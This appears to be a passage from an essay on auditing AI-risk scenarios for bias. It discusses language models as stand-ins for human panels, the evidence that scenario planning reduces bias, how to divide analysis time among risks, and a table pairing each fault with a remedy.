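Assessors can easily mistake criticism of a vision for an answer to the danger. If inspectors couldn't find the chips, *AI 2040* would need a new plan, but it might still be right about superintelligence. Assessors can also have a favourite vision, so somebody with a different one should check their work.

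### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can simulate a panel of Filipino office workers and Central Asian cleaners in a minute, while assembling a real one takes months. The study by Barnett and colleagues shows both the appeal and the limits of this approach. The public's 31 remedies for political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways. A model rewrote stories about manipulation as if a government had adopted different combinations. A model then rated how severe, widespread and plausible the harm was in each version, imitating ratings by ordinary people.

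The model imitated people's ratings fairly well on average. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people harmed and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. But in the larger set of stories that the team used to develop the model's instructions, people hardly agreed with one another (their average reliability score was 0.07), so a model can match the group's average without representing any of its members.

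Barnett and colleagues found no consistent differences between demographic groups, and their model didn't match one group significantly better than another. This is reassuring, but only 109 people took part, all in the United States, and about 13 of them were Black. The participants also rated GPT-4's stories instead of writing their own, so the study can't show whether a model would invent the same dangers they would.

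How well a language model can simulate people's fears depends partly on whose fears are in its training text. Language models learn mostly from published and online writing, much of it in English, including plenty of science fiction and forum posts about AI. A cleaner who has never written about AI contributes very little to that text, so a model simulating her may be repeating what journalists and novelists think cleaners fear. Barnett and colleagues cite research showing that simulated people can be too uniform and can become caricatures, especially when they belong to marginalised groups. They oppose substituting simulated opinion for data from real people.

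To find out how serious this is, researchers could collect 100 stories from cleaners in Almaty and 100 from a model playing them, all written from the same brief. If the technician appeared far more often in the model's stories than in the cleaners', the model would be reproducing other people's fears. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to use models as critics, for example to suggest actors to add to a grid.

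### Does scenario planning reduce bias at all?

Scenario planners have long claimed that considering several futures makes people less biased. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) finds that the literature mostly asserts that scenario planning is effective and rarely demonstrates it well. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and also complained that there was too little research.

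Some experiments on scenario planning are encouraging. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), people given scenarios chose strategies that worked across many futures more often than people given forecasts, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, a laboratory study, analysing several scenarios helped players of a business game abandon a strategy that had stopped working.

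Other results are less clear. An experiment in 1993 found that scenarios made business students less confident in their predictions, while one in 1996 found that they made psychology students more confident. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that participants in four companies became more intuitive in their decision-making, which could reduce a bias or increase it.

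*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) is the most useful study for AI scenarios, though it is about roads, railways and ports. In three workshops, American transport experts judged real investments. Each expert first studied one scenario with a group, then saw the others. At one workshop, almost 70 per cent of judgements had changed by the end, but average confidence only rose from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

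Seeing a single scenario shifted experts' judgements towards the projects that their group had found useful in it. When experts changed their minds about those projects, 63 per cent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 per cent for all projects. At another workshop, experts became more flexible after seeing several scenarios, and the share of their choices that committed money to specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent.

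There was no control group, so a day of discussion might have had some of these effects without any scenarios. Still, the results suggest that a government which reads only *AI 2027* will gradually come to favour whatever fits that scenario. That is a good reason to read a second one, but none of these experiments measured whether a second scenario corrects the bias that comes from the first author's nationality or class.

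### What correction costs

More scenarios mean less time for each. If a ministry needs two working days to work through one, the 16 combinations in the small grid would take more than six weeks.

Dividing the time equally would also be a mistake. Suppose one scenario is a pandemic with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10 million people, and another is a faulty benefits system with a 50 per cent chance of killing 200. The expected deaths are 100,000 and 100. If the ministry divided 100 working days in proportion to these numbers, the benefits system would get less than an hour.

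The ministry should instead compare how much another week of work on each risk would achieve. A week on the benefits system might remove nearly all of that risk and save about 100 lives on average. The pandemic risk is much larger, so an extra week that cut it by only a thousandth might also save about 100. In that case, the ministry should do both.

The numbers can contain the bias that the ministry is trying to correct. If the true chance of the pandemic is one in 10,000, its expected deaths fall to 1,000. The severity estimate is just as disputable. Bostrom once assumed a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people would live in the future. On that assumption, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives today. Any scenario that ends in extinction will then outweigh every scenario that doesn't. Cremer and Kemp suggest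 that a risk should have to meet a minimum level of plausibility before it gets significant resources. That would help, but somebody would still have to judge what is plausible.

A reasonable compromise would be to allocate most of the time by estimated benefit and reserve perhaps a fifth for scenarios that outsiders take seriously but the ministry's staff do not. The staff could drop any of these scenarios after a year if nobody had found evidence for it.

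### Which remedy for which fault

These remedies correct different faults, so an auditor should identify the fault before choosing one.

| Fault | Remedy to try first | In the technician's story |
|---|---|---|
| The authors never considered an actor | Morphological analysis, with rows added by outsiders | Add the company that gave the model away |
| They know little about the people harmed | Co-authors from that group, from the start | Airport cleaners describe the first week |
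| Every group had the same briefing | Different briefings | One group starts with laboratory accidents |
| Every story assumes the same kind of world | Causal layered analysis | Replace the barbarian with the shared well |
| Only one rescue seems possible | Vision assessment | Compare the Californian vaccine with a public one from India |
| A funder rewards one kind of story | Several funders, and publication of rejected drafts | Publish the drafts that blamed the company |
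| A probability or date is wrong | Experiments and better forecasts | Test whether four months is enough |

An institute that can adopt only one remedy should probably commission a second scenario from people in a different social position, give them a different briefing, and publish both scenarios together. If both have the same villain, the institute will have slightly better grounds for its choice. Otherwise, readers will at least know that the villain was a choice.
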